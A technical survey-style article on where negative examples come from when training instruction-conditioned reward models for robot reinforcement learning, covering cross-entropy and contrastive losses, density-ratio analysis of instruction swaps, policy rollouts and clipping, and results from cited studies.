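# Sources of Negative Examples for Instruction-Conditioned Reward Learning

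## What an instruction-conditioned reward model is and why it needs negative examples

An instruction-conditioned reward model is a learned function that takes an instruction and a record of an agent's behaviour, and scores how well the behaviour fulfils the instruction. The agent is typically a robot arm or a figure in a simulated world, and the instruction is a short sentence such as "open the drawer". Engineers use the score in place of a hand-written reward when they train agents by reinforcement learning.

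Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. A policy, the program that chooses the agent's next action, makes an attempt at the task. The attempt leaves a trajectory, which is the sequence of observations (usually camera images) and actions from beginning to end. A reward function scores the trajectory, or each step of it, and the learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, a paper on reward models for robots, write this as a search for the policy parameters $\phi$ with the highest expected score:

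$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(o_{1:T};\, c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the instruction, $o_{1:T}$ are the observations that the policy produces over $T$ steps, and $R_\theta$ is the reward model. The formula does not include true success, so if $R_\theta$ gives high scores to the wrong behaviour, the policy learns that behaviour.

Rewards quickly become hard to write by hand. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gives the example instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks". A hand-written check has to accept an L in any position and orientation, however the blue blocks around it are scattered, and each new instruction needs its own check. A learned model can in principle pick up the rule from examples.

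Suppose a robot arm at a table with a ball, a red box and a blue box is given the instruction "put the ball in the red box". In four attempts, it puts the ball in the red box, puts it in the blue box, drops it on the way, and doesn't move. A useful reward model scores the first attempt high and the other three clearly lower.

### Final states, whole trajectories and progress

Reward models differ in how much of the attempt they take as input. The model of Bahdanau and colleagues takes a single state and outputs the probability that this state satisfies the instruction. The policy receives a reward of 1 when the probability exceeds one half and 0 otherwise. Positive examples are easy to collect for a single-state model, since a picture of the ball in the red box is enough. But a final state does not show what happened before it, so for some instructions it cannot establish whether the attempt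 succeeded. A dropped ball, for example, can look much like a ball that nobody touched.

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) uses BabyAI, a simulated grid world with commands in simple English, such as "pick up a box in front of you". Whether the agent picked up the right box depends on where the box was at the start, so the reward model is a network with memory that takes the whole trajectory and gives one score at the end. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) also scores whole episodes, on a scale from 1 (no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (every requirement met).

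A third design scores every frame. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) distinguishes success detection, a yes-or-no decision about the final goal, from progress estimation, which estimates how much of an unfinished task is complete at the current observation. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) train a progress model. For a successful recording of $T$ frames, the target at frame $t$ is $t/T$, so the middle frame should score 0.5 and the last frame 1. A good progress model's score rises and then falls for the dropped ball, and stays near zero for the motionless arm. The policy gets feedback before the attempt is over, which helps on long tasks.

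### The loss, and what happens without negatives

The simplest way to train a reward model is as a yes-or-no classifier. A positive example is an instruction–behaviour pair that training uses as matching, and a negative example is a pair that training uses as non-matching. Let $D_\theta(c,\tau)$ be the model's output, between 0 and 1, for instruction $c$ and trajectory $\tau$. Żołna and colleagues, like Bahdanau and colleagues before them with a single state in place of $\tau$, minimise the binary cross-entropy:

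$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim P}\big[-\log D_\theta(c,\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,\tau)\sim N}\big[-\log\big(1 - D_\theta(c,\tau)\big)\big]$$

$P$ is the set of positives, $N$ is the set of negatives, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples from the given set. The first term is the penalty on positives, which is zero when the model outputs 1, about 0.11 when it outputs 0.9, and about 2.30 when it outputs 0.1 (with natural logarithms). It grows without limit as the output nears 0. The second term reverses this penalty for negatives, so a high output on a negative gets a large penalty.

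If the dataset contains only successes, the second term of the loss disappears. The remaining term is never negative, and a model that outputs 1 for every input brings it to exactly zero, so that model is an optimal solution. It is useless as a reward, though, because the blue box, the dropped ball and the motionless arm all score 1, and a policy cannot improve when every behaviour gets the same reward. A real network may not reach this constant output, but nothing in the loss penalizes it.

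With the second term back, a constant output no longer gives a low loss. A model that outputs the same $p$ everywhere has a loss of $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where it is about 1.39. To do better, the model has to give different outputs on the positives and negatives. Which differences it learns depends on the negatives, because an ideal classifier recovers a density ratio, which is how much more often a case occurs among the positives than among the negatives.

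Other scoring schemes have the same hole in a different place. If every training episode carries a 5 on the five-point scale, the constant 5 makes no errors. A progress model cannot get away with a constant, because its targets rise from 0 to 1 within each recording, but it can get away with a clock. Zhang and colleagues saw this risk and attached position information only to the first frame, since a model that knows each frame's place in the sequence can compute progress without using the picture. Even a model that does use the picture may ignore the instruction. If it has met only matching pairs, "a ball is now in some box" predicts the end of the recording perfectly well. So Zhang and colleagues add a second sum to their loss, over recordings that do not belong to the instruction, with a target of zero at every frame:

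$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R_\theta(o_{1:t},c) - t/T\big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_\theta(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},c)^2$$

The second sum does the job that $N$ does in the cross-entropy.

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) learns from successes alone by using prediction instead of classification. It trains a model to predict how a numerical encoding of the scene should change over the next few frames if the task is going well. The reward compares the predicted change with the actual one. A change of similar size in the predicted direction scores high, a change in the opposite direction scores below zero, and a stalled arm scores poorly because the change is too small. The model can't succeed in training by answering "yes" to everything, because each training example has its own target. Negatives are therefore necessary only for models that learn to output a verdict or a progress value,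 which covers most of the work on the subject.

Those models also need more than a handful of negatives. Training pushes a policy toward whatever scores well, and the policy will reach states that were not in the reward model's training data. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes policies that exploit a success classifier by reaching states it wrongly labels as successes. It argues that, with a fixed training set, preventing this would require negatives covering the entire state space, but no dataset comes close to that.

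*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) tested Robometer, a general-purpose robot reward model, on real tabletop tasks. On a failed pour that a person had given 0.4 credit, the model's score rose to 0.77 because of the cup's motion alone. On a cup-stacking task, it predicted progress of around 0.5 before any cup had moved. Reinforcement learning with this reward reduced the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%, over 20 trials each, even though the reward also included a person's success label for each training episode. The problem was that Robometer's training data contained several kinds of failure but lacked negatives that resembled these mistakes.

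### Why the datasets contain so few failures

Most robot recordings were made to train a policy by imitation, that is, by copying the recorded actions. A recording of a robot dropping a ball is harmful for this purpose because it teaches the policy to drop it. Operators therefore record until they succeed, and curators discard the failed attempts.

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) is the standard example. It pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot, and used the collection to train imitation policies. Builders of reward models later used the same collection. Lee and colleagues gave every episode they took from it the top score of 5, reasoning that a demonstration is by nature a success. The ReWiND model relies on the same assumption.

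Some attempts fail during data collection. *DROID* (2024), another large set of robot recordings, labels each attempt as successful or not. About 76,000 attempts were marked successful and about 16,000, or roughly one in six, "not successful". The release includes the failures, but the dataset's official size does not count them.

Tian and colleagues give further reasons for the shortage of negative examples that have little to do with imitation. A language model can easily generate millions of examples of bad text, whereas a robot fails in real time and may break its hardware, damage nearby objects or injure people. Organisations also withhold many of the failures they record. Tian and colleagues argue that estimating a reward model's uncertainty would not remove the need for negative examples, because successes alone provide almost no information about how often the model wrongly approves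 a failure.

Failure data is becoming less scarce. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) assembled a million trajectories, deliberately including failed ones, and *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) offers 124,354 simulated trajectories of successful and failed policy attempts. Collecting negatives directly is practical for a single known task. In *PAKT* (2026), the classifier had about 3,000 negative and 1,500 positive images for each task, and the negatives included parts pushed only halfway into their slots. This is not practical for a model that must handle any instruction a user might type, so most work still creates negatives from successes or takes them from the policy.

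### Where negatives can come from

The ball and the boxes illustrate the main sources of negative examples. An instruction swap pairs the recording of the ball landing in the red box with an instruction from another trajectory, such as "open the drawer". A near-miss instruction is written to be slightly wrong for the recording, such as "put the ball in the blue box". Clipping ends the recording while the ball is still in the air. Rewinding plays part of the recording backwards, so the ball appears to leave the box and return to the table. A policy rollout is the agent's own attempt at the instruction, and it is used as a negative however it ended, usually because nobody has checked whether it succeeded. A labelled failure is a real attempt, such as the dropped ball, that a person or a checking program has marked as unsuccessful.

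### Two meanings of "false negative"

Using policy rollouts as negative examples creates a separate problem, because some rollouts succeed. If the agent puts the ball in the red box as instructed, training still treats the attempt as a negative. Żołna et al. and Bahdanau et al. both call these mislabeled attempts false negatives.

Elsewhere the same phrase means an error in the finished reward. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, use "false negative" for a correct trajectory that the reward model fails to reward, and *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) defines a "false negative reward" in much the same way. Work on failure detectors can turn the terms upside down. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) a "positive" is a trajectory in which the policy fails, so a false positive is an alarm over a run that went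 well. From here on the terms have these fixed meanings:

| Term | Where the error lies | With "put the ball in the red box" |
|---|---|---|
| False negative | In the training label: a pair that matches serves as a negative | The ball is in the red box, and training uses the attempt as a negative |
| Missed success | In the trained reward: a low score for behaviour that fulfils the instruction | The ball is in the red box, and the model scores it low |
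| False positive | In the trained reward: a high score for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction | The ball is in the blue box, and the model scores it high |

False negatives in the training set tend to make the trained model miss successes, while gaps in the negatives tend to produce false positives. Several experiments suggest that false positives do more damage than missed successes. When the 2019 study flipped rewards at random, learning declined sharply as false positives increased but was much less affected by missed successes. Huang and colleagues also found false positives more harmful in simulated games and navigation tasks. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) reports a similar pattern for robots that use a success detector to decide when to move on to the next command. Errors at a rate of 10% did no harm, but at higher rates false positives did severe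 harm and missed successes only moderate harm.

That last study also points out a weakness in its own test. Its artificial errors were independent from one moment to the next, so a success that the detector missed once had a good chance of registering at the next check. The errors of a reward model that has learned from false negatives are unlikely to be independent in this way. If training has taught the model to reject the way this particular policy sets the ball down in the red box, it may reject every such placement, and we can infer little about that case from a tolerance measured with random errors.

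## How the choice of negatives sets what the reward measures

An ideal classifier recovers the ratio of the density of positives to the density of negatives, so two reward models with the same network, positives and loss can still measure different things if their negatives differ.

### The ratio behind the score

Write $x$ for an instruction–trajectory pair $(c,\tau)$. Let $p_+(x)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn positive is $x$, let $p_-(x)$ be the same for a randomly drawn negative, and suppose training uses $k$ negatives for every positive. The pair $x$ then contributes

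$$-\,p_+(x)\log D(x)\;-\;k\,p_-(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big)$$

to the cross-entropy. If the network can set $D(x)$ separately for every $x$, we can minimise each contribution on its own. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_+/D = k\,p_-/(1-D)$, so

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_+(x)}{p_+(x)+k\,p_-(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}=\log\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}-\log k .$$

The left side of the second equation is the logit, the raw number that the network maps to the range from 0 to 1. A case four times as common among the positives as among the negatives gets $D^*=0.8$ when $k=1$ and $0.5$ when $k=4$. Changing $k$ doesn't change the ranking because it shifts every logit by the same amount, but changing $p_-$ can.

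The usual source for this argument is Gutmann and Hyvärinen's *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010), which proposed the method of that name for fitting probability models. The method trains a classifier to separate real data from artificial noise whose density is known. The classifier learns the ratio of the two densities, which then gives the density of the data. Their longer paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012), notes that others had already described the link between classification and density ratios. It also proves that the noise has to cover every region where there are data, a condition that matters a good deal for rewards. For example, if the data are all positive numbers and the noise is all negative numbers, the classifier separates them perfectly and we learn nothing about how the data are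 distributed.

A worse case arises in reward learning when an instruction-behaviour pair occurs in neither the positives nor the negatives. Both terms of the loss are then zero for that pair, the formula gives $0/0$, and every output is equally optimal.

### What each source puts in the denominator

In the example of the robot arm with the ball and the two boxes, we assume that the dataset contains two instructions, "put the ball in the red box" and "put the ball in the blue box", in equal numbers, and that the experts always succeed. We treat all trajectories with the same outcome as one case, set $k=1$, and consider only the scores for the red-box instruction.

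Instruction swaps, in their simplest form, draw the instruction and the trajectory independently. The negatives then have density $p(c)\,p(\tau)$, the positives have $p(c)\,p(\tau\mid c)$, and the ideal logit is

$$\log\frac{p(\tau\mid c)}{p(\tau)} .$$

This is the pointwise mutual information of instruction and trajectory, which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that a language model that learns to tell real word–context pairs from random ones has the same ideal score, minus $\log k$.

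In the example, half of all recordings end with the ball in the red box, so the right box gets $D^*=1/(1+\tfrac12)=0.67$. The wrong box gets $0/(0+\tfrac12)=0$. The dropped ball appears in no recording, so its score is undetermined. The right box scores below 1 because half of the independent draws pair a red-box recording with its own instruction. Żołna and colleagues avoid this by drawing the replacement from all instructions except the original, which would raise the right box's score to 1 here.

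The example makes swaps look better than they would with more instructions. With a thousand instructions instead of two, the wrong box would still have an ideal score of 0, but only about one swap in a thousand would pair it with the red-box instruction. Most of the others would pair that instruction with drawers and light switches. Near-miss instructions give more weight to informative cases like the wrong box.

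Policy rollouts replace $p(\tau)$ with the behaviour of the current policy $\pi$ on the same instruction. With $p_E$ for the experts, the ideal logit is

$$\log\frac{p_E(\tau\mid c)}{\pi(\tau\mid c)} .$$

If the policy succeeds in 20% of its attempts, placing the ball in the right box scores $1/(1+0.2)=0.83$. At 90% success, the same placement scores $1/(1+0.9)=0.53$. Once the policy matches the experts completely, the ratio is 1, the logit is 0, and everything the policy does scores 0.5. The score falls because successful rollouts are false negatives, and a better policy produces more of them. Any failure the policy produces scores 0, since the experts never produce it.

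With clipping, the denominator becomes $p_{\text{cut}}(\tau\mid c)$, the distribution of unfinished expert recordings, and the ratio measures completeness. The finished placement scores 1 because no clipped recording contains it, while the ball still in the gripper above the box scores 0. But neither finished nor clipped recordings show a ball in the blue box under the red-box instruction, so clipping alone does not constrain the score for that case.

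Sources can be combined, and the terms then add up in the denominator:

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_+(x)}{p_+(x)+\sum_i k_i\,p_-^{(i)}(x)},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of negatives from source $i$ per positive. Take a third of the negatives from each of the three sources. With a policy at 20% success, the right box scores $1/(1+\tfrac13(0.5+0.2+0))=0.81$. At 90% it scores 0.68, and with a perfect policy 0.67. The decline is much gentler than with rollouts alone, because two thirds of the negatives do not depend on the policy. Żołna and colleagues combine their sources differently: one network has a separate output for each kind of negative, and the policy receives the average of the resulting rewards.

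The table gives the ideal scores for "put the ball in the red box". "Open" means that any score is optimal.

| Source of negatives | Ball in red box | Ball in blue box | Ball still in gripper | Ball dropped on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction swaps | 0.67 | 0 | open | open |
| Policy rollouts, 20% success | 0.83 | 0 if the policy does it | 0 if the policy does it | 0 if the policy does it |
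| Policy rollouts, 90% success | 0.53 | 0 if the policy does it | 0 if the policy does it | 0 if the policy does it |
| Clipping | 1 | open | 0 | open |
| A third of each, 20% success | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 if the policy does it |
| Labelled failures | 1 | 0 if recorded | 0 if recorded | 0 if recorded |

### Why a policy finds the open cells

An open cell may be harmless, because the network's output for a dropped ball might happen to be low. But if the model scores even a few kinds of unconstrained behaviour highly, a policy that makes thousands of attempts has a fair chance of finding one of them.

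A model trained only on swaps in the two-box dataset can separate the positives from the negatives perfectly by detecting whether the arm moves toward the red side of the table. This cue appears much earlier than the placement and may be easier to see. Nothing in the training set contradicts it, so there is also reason to expect high scores for a policy that carries the ball over the red box and hovers there.

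Results from Żołna and colleagues fit this account. They trained a reward on swapped expert demonstrations alone, for simulated tasks such as "put the green ball next to the red key". With their full set of about 250,000 demonstrations, the resulting policy succeeded in only 53.1% of episodes. Adding a second reward trained on clipped demonstrations raised success to 99.6%. They suspect that the agent had exploited the swap-trained reward, which had not been trained on any agent trajectories. With an eighth of the demonstrations, however, swaps alone reached 97.9% and the clipped negatives added about one point, so whether a policy exploits flaws in the reward seems to depend partly on luck.

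Rollouts have an advantage over any fixed set of negatives because they change with the policy. As soon as the policy starts to hang the ball over the box, those attempts enter the training set as negatives and their score drops. But Bahdanau and colleagues keep only the 100,000 most recent instruction–state pairs, so a mistake that the policy gave up long ago eventually disappears from the negatives. The loss then no longer penalizes the network for accepting that mistake, though the network may still reject it.

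### Specific instructions score higher than general ones

As a side effect, mutual information can give a specific instruction a higher score than a general one, even when an attempt fulfils both completely. If we add a third, equally common instruction to the example, "put the ball in a box", and the experts use each box half the time when following it, the red box still accounts for half of all recordings. For a ball in the red box, the red-box instruction has a ratio of $1/0.5=2$ and a score of 0.67, as before, while the general instruction has a ratio of $0.5/0.5=1$ and a score of 0.5.

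More generally, let $S_c$ be the set of trajectories that fulfil $c$, and suppose the experts produce them in the same proportions as the dataset as a whole. Then every fulfilling trajectory has

$$\log\frac{p(\tau\mid c)}{p(\tau)}=-\log p(S_c),$$

so the score for success depends on how rarely the dataset fulfils the instruction. In the example every recording ends with the ball in some box. Fulfilling "put the ball in a box" is no evidence that anyone gave that instruction, and swaps cannot teach the model anything about it.

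This offset does not by itself harm a policy working on one instruction, because it is the same for every success. It matters when someone applies a single cut-off to scores for different instructions, or uses the model to choose the instruction that best describes a video.

*On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information* (2022) describes the same bias in statistics: pointwise mutual information gives higher scores to sparser events. Models that learn to match images with captions by contrasting correct pairs with mismatched ones show a partly similar bias. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that a short correct text such as "a picture with a dog" could score below a detailed caption that was wrong. The ratio predicts a disadvantage for the short text, but it does not predict another of their findings, that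 correct but overly detailed captions often lost to slightly wrong ones too. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which captions of medium detail dominate.

The models also recognised "leopard" better than "feline". One version of CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, had an average precision of 24.9% when queried with general labels directly, and 58.7% when each general label took the highest score among the specific labels under it. But average precision depends only on how images rank under a single label, so adding a constant to all of that label's scores would not change it. Something besides the specificity effect must therefore contribute to the gap. The training data are a plausible cause, since a model trained on a dataset rich in general labels had a gap of only about three points.

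### Scoring the instruction instead of the behaviour

Bayes' rule turns the mutual-information reward around:

$$\log\frac{p(\tau\mid c)}{p(\tau)}=\log p(c\mid\tau)-\log p(c).$$

The first term on the right is the likelihood of the instruction given the video. A pretrained video-language model can estimate it without reward training by processing the video and then adding up the log-probabilities of the instruction's words.

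Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) tried using the instruction's likelihood given the video as the reward in *TOPReward*. They found it less effective than their main method, which presents the video with the statement that it completes the instruction and uses the log-probability of the answer "True". They suspect that the instruction becomes more likely when the objects it names are in view. For example, if the instruction is "peel the apple", a visible apple makes the word "apple" likely whether or not anyone peels it.

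Their alternative leaves out $\log p(c)$, but there is a good case for subtracting it when matching images with captions. *MASS* (2025) points out that a captioning model favours wording that is common in its training text, whatever the image shows, and uses pointwise mutual information to remove this bias. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that a language model with no access to the image could often pick the correct caption in existing tests. It also notes that the correction tends to inflate the scores of rarer texts.

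Subtracting $\log p(c)$ does little for a robot's reward. The instruction is fixed throughout an attempt, so this term is constant and cannot change which attempt, or which moment within it, scores highest. The reward can still rise just because an apple is visible, since seeing one makes "apple" more likely than its base rate. A classifier trained on instructions swapped in from unrelated scenes can make the same mistake, because the presence of an apple is often enough to identify the true instruction.

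Asking the model for a verdict seems to avoid some of this. On 150 successful robot episodes, the mean log-probability of "True" was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task. Because Chen and colleagues took the wrong instructions from different tasks, this comparison tests the model against swapped instructions. It doesn't show how the model would score an incomplete attempt, such as someone picking up an apple but not peeling it.

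### Negatives that nobody collects

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses all trajectories other than the demonstrated ones as implicit negatives. It assumes that an expert chooses a trajectory with probability proportional to $\exp(r(\tau))$, and finds the reward that makes the experts' behaviour most likely. Because probabilities have to add up to 1, making the demonstrated trajectories more likely makes the others less likely.

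Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, applied the method to instructions in simulated houses, such as "move the cup to the bed". The gradient for one task is

$$\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho^{\text{demo}}(s,a)-\rho^*_\theta(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s,a),$$

where $\rho^{\text{demo}}(s,a)$ is how often the demonstrations take action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho^*_\theta(s,a)$ is how often the optimal policy for the current reward would do so. Each update raises the reward where the demonstrations go and lowers it where the current reward would send an agent.

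Suppose the reward starts equal for the right box, the wrong box and the dropped ball. The corresponding policy produces each outcome a third of the time, while the experts always choose the right box. The update raises the reward for the right box with weight $1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$ and lowers the reward for each of the others with weight $\tfrac13$. Once the reward for the right box is 3 units higher than for the other two, the policy chooses it 91% of the time and the upward weight falls to 0.09. When the policy matches the demonstrations, the gradient is zero and the reward stops changing.

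A classifier trained on rollouts can keep changing even after the policy matches the experts. For a given case, the gradient on the classifier's logit is $p_+(1-D)-p_-D$, whereas the gradient on the reward in inverse reinforcement learning is $p_+-p_-$. When the policy matches the experts, $p_+=p_-$, so the reward gradient is zero whatever the reward is, but the classifier gradient is zero only at $D=\tfrac12$. Training therefore continues to lower the high scores that taught the policy to match the experts, moving them toward $\tfrac12$.

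Fu and colleagues compared the inverse method with the classifier on 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts. To make the test fair, they paired both with an exact planner, which computes the best policy instead of searching for it by trial. Both reached 66.9% success in the training houses, but in new houses the inverse method reached 36.4% and the classifier 28.3%. Their explanation is that the classifier's output is not the true reward, so an agent that optimises it in a new environment may not behave correctly. The method of Bahdanau and colleagues reached 15.1% in the new houses, but it was run with a trial-and-error learner, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of its negatives.

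The eight-point margin is an average over three runs. The inverse method was still far below the ceiling of 65.7%, reached by a model trained directly on the true reward. A common error was that the learned rewards credited the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down, much like the case of the ball hanging over the box.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because every update requires the optimal policy for the current reward. Fu and colleagues could compute that policy because they had divided the houses into grids and knew the result of every action. Once trained, the reward needs only images and the instruction, but when they used it to train an ordinary trial-and-error learner in new houses, success fell to 8.0%. Much of that drop was probably due to the learner, since training it on the true reward gave only 9.2%.

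### Where the theory stops

The scores of 0.67 and 0.53 apply only to a classifier with unlimited data and flexibility. Real trajectories almost never repeat exactly, so a large network can memorise which recordings are positives, output 1 for those and 0 for the rest, and reach almost zero loss even when the policy is as good as the experts. Żołna and colleagues point out that when the agent is perfect, the classifier can lower its loss only by learning quirks of the demonstrations that have nothing to do with the task.

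A small network has the opposite problem, because it cannot fit every ratio at once. In Levy and Goldberg's word model with $k=1$, the loss was 31.4% away from its optimum with 100 numbers per word and 7.4% away with 1,000. They also show that because the loss weights each pair by how often it occurs, a model with too little capacity tends to fit common pairs better than rare ones. In a reward model trained on swaps, the rare pairs include the wrong box.

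Gutmann and Hyvärinen show that with enough noise samples the choice of noise hardly affects accuracy, provided that the noise covers the data and the model can represent the true density. Adding more swaps does not add failures such as dropped balls. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's practical advice is more useful here. They recommend noise that resembles the data, since a classifier can separate very different noise without learning much about the data's structure.

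Some reward models use a batch loss instead of a yes-or-no classifier, so the model has to pick the matching candidate from several. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) showed that the ideal score in this set-up again estimates the ratio $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) adds that the loss fixes this ratio only up to an arbitrary factor for each condition. If the model picks among trajectories for one instruction, each instruction gets its own factor, which doesn't change how its trajectories rank. If it picks among instructions for one trajectory, the factor can differ from trajectory to trajectory, so the scores of two attempts at the same instruction may not be comparable. Ryu and colleagues remove this ambiguity, which a yes-or-no classifier doesn't have,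 by adding batches in which no candidate matches.

Finally, many systems apply a cut-off to the score instead of using it directly. With the cut-off of one half that Bahdanau and colleagues use, an ideal classifier gives the policy a reward only when $p_+/p_-$ exceeds $k$. The number of negatives therefore affects what counts as success, although it had no effect on the ranking. With three swaps per positive instead of one, the ball in the red box would score $1/(1+1.5)=0.4$ and earn no reward. Bahdanau and colleagues train on equal numbers of positives and negatives, which keeps $k$ at 1. If all rollouts served as negatives at that ratio, a policy with 90% success would exceed the cut-off by 0.03, less than the expected error of a real network, and a perfect policy would score 0.5 and receive no reward.

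## Negatives from pairing a trajectory with another instruction

An instruction swap is a successful recording paired with an instruction drawn from another recording in the dataset and labeled as non-matching. Making swaps requires no new recordings or human labels. A dataset of 1,000 recordings, each with its own instruction, contains 1,000 matching pairs and 999,000 possible swaps.

In 2020, Żołna and colleagues created negatives by pairing trajectories with other instructions, a method they called Fake Conditioning. *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions* (2021) used mismatched routes and directions as negatives for a model that judges navigation instructions. Later systems set the target for a mismatched pair as the answer "no", a lower score than the matching pair's, or zero progress.

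### Swaps in a yes-or-no classifier

LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning) is a reward model that Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*. It takes the image at the start of the attempt, the current image and the instruction, and outputs the probability that the change between the two images fulfils the instruction. It receives no images from in between, so it cannot evaluate an instruction such as "move in a circle slowly".

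In simulation, a robot arm moved at random for 50,000 short episodes at a table with a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. A program then described what had changed in each episode. For the real robot, Nair and colleagues took 3,000 episodes from a robot that was still learning to use a desk, and paid crowdworkers to write a command for what it had done. None of these episodes were demonstrations, but because the labels described what the robot did, almost any episode counted as a success at something. The crowdworkers had to name only what the robot had completed, so an arm that tried to pick up a marker and missed might get the command "reach to the marker".

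Each training batch balances matching pairs against two kinds of negative. For "open the left drawer", the matching pair shows the drawer closed and then open. A swapped pair keeps the instruction but takes both images from an episode with a different instruction, such as one where the robot moved a stapler. A reversed pair keeps the instruction and both images but puts the image of the open drawer first. The loss is binary cross-entropy.

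Nair and colleagues used the reward for planning. A planner samples many action sequences, a video-prediction model predicts the image each would lead to, and LOReL scores the results. The planner then samples again around the best sequences before the robot moves. This method succeeded in 56% of attempts across six simulated tasks, over 25 percentage points more than the best alternative, which imitated the recorded actions. On the real robot, it succeeded in 66% of attempts across five tasks, with ten attempts at each. The table shows the effect of removing one kind of negative.

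| Negatives in training | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps and reversed pairs | 56% | 66% |
| Swaps only | 55% | 36% |
| Reversed pairs only | 27% | not tested |

Without swaps, the model fitted its training data much more easily but gave a worse reward, probably because it can often order two images correctly without using the instruction. On the real robot, removing reversed pairs lowered success only on tasks in which the robot had to move an object. Success fell from 90% to 30% for opening the left drawer, from 40% to 0% for opening the right drawer, and from 50% to 0% for moving the stapler, while reaching for the marker and reaching for the cabinet stayed at 70% and 80%. Each figure is rough because the robot made only ten attempts per task, but the pattern is consistent across tasks.

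The mix of instructions also matters. Annotators had marked almost half of the real episodes as showing the robot doing nothing, or as impossible to make out. Nair and colleagues normally removed these episodes, and keeping them reduced success from 66% to 26%. They suggest that "do nothing" episodes may dominate the batches and the negatives, which makes it harder to learn how the other instructions differ.

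### Every other pair in the batch

A contrastive loss takes its swaps from whatever else is in the training batch. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024) use one in *Video-Language Critic*, a reward model that scores a video against a caption at every time step. For a batch of $N$ videos $v^i$ with captions $c^i$, the model computes a score $S$ for every combination, and the loss for choosing the right caption is

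$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp S(v^i,c^i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp S(v^i,c^j)} .$$

The fraction is the correct caption's share. In a batch of four with equal scores, every caption gets a share of 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. If the correct caption scores 3 points above the others, its share is 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14.

Training lowers each wrong caption's score in proportion to its current share. If one wrong caption in this batch scores 1 point below the correct one, it gets a share of 0.25 and the other two get 0.03 each, so most of the correction goes to the confusing caption. A yes-or-no classifier also corrects its worst errors most strongly, but here the size of each correction also depends on the other captions' scores. Either method benefits from this only if the batch contains a confusing caption.

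Alakuijala and colleagues average this loss with the reverse loss, in which the model chooses the right video for each caption. This removes the ambiguity of one-directional batch losses, because a score that minimizes both losses can differ from the log density ratio only by a single constant. The scores of two attempts at the same instruction are therefore comparable.

They also add a ranking loss that penalises any drop in score between consecutive steps of a successful video. Failed attempts, when available, enter the batch as videos without captions, so they can serve only as negatives.

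The tests used Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot tasks, and always combined the learned reward with a signal for true success. Alakuijala and colleagues measured each policy at the point in training where a policy trained on Meta-World's hand-written reward solves the task. Across 25 tasks, policies trained on the success signal alone reached 58% success. Adding a critic trained on Meta-World videos raised this to 78%, and adding one trained only on videos of real robots from Open X-Embodiment raised it to 63%.

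On six tasks the critic had not seen in training, policies reached 72% with the critic, 59% with a reward of LOReL's design and 41% with the success signal alone. The 13-point lead over LOReL does not show which loss is better. The uncertainties are nearly as large, at about 11 points for the critic and 9 for LOReL. The two rewards shared most training details, but the LOReL version received only two frames and had no ranking loss. Alakuijala and colleagues also report giving failed attempts to three of the other rewards, but do not list LOReL among them.

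### Zero progress, or "no match"

When a trajectory is paired with another instruction, a progress model is usually trained to predict zero at every frame. ReWiND (Zhang et al.) uses this target, as does Robometer (Liang et al.) when comparing trajectories from two different tasks.

A target of 0 can be wrong even when the trajectory never fulfills the swapped instruction. A recording of a robot putting a ball in the blue box begins with the arm picking up the ball, which is also the first step of "put the ball in the red box". Suppose the picture of the lifted ball, paired with the red-box instruction, has a target of 0.4 when it comes from a red-box recording. The same picture with the same instruction has a target of 0 when it comes from a blue-box recording. If both cases are equally common, predicting 0.2 minimizes the squared error, so the model learns to undervalue a necessary step.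 *ARS* (2026) avoids this problem in a test set of 500 trajectories by using only mismatches in which the robot never approaches the swapped instruction's object or makes progress on that instruction's task.

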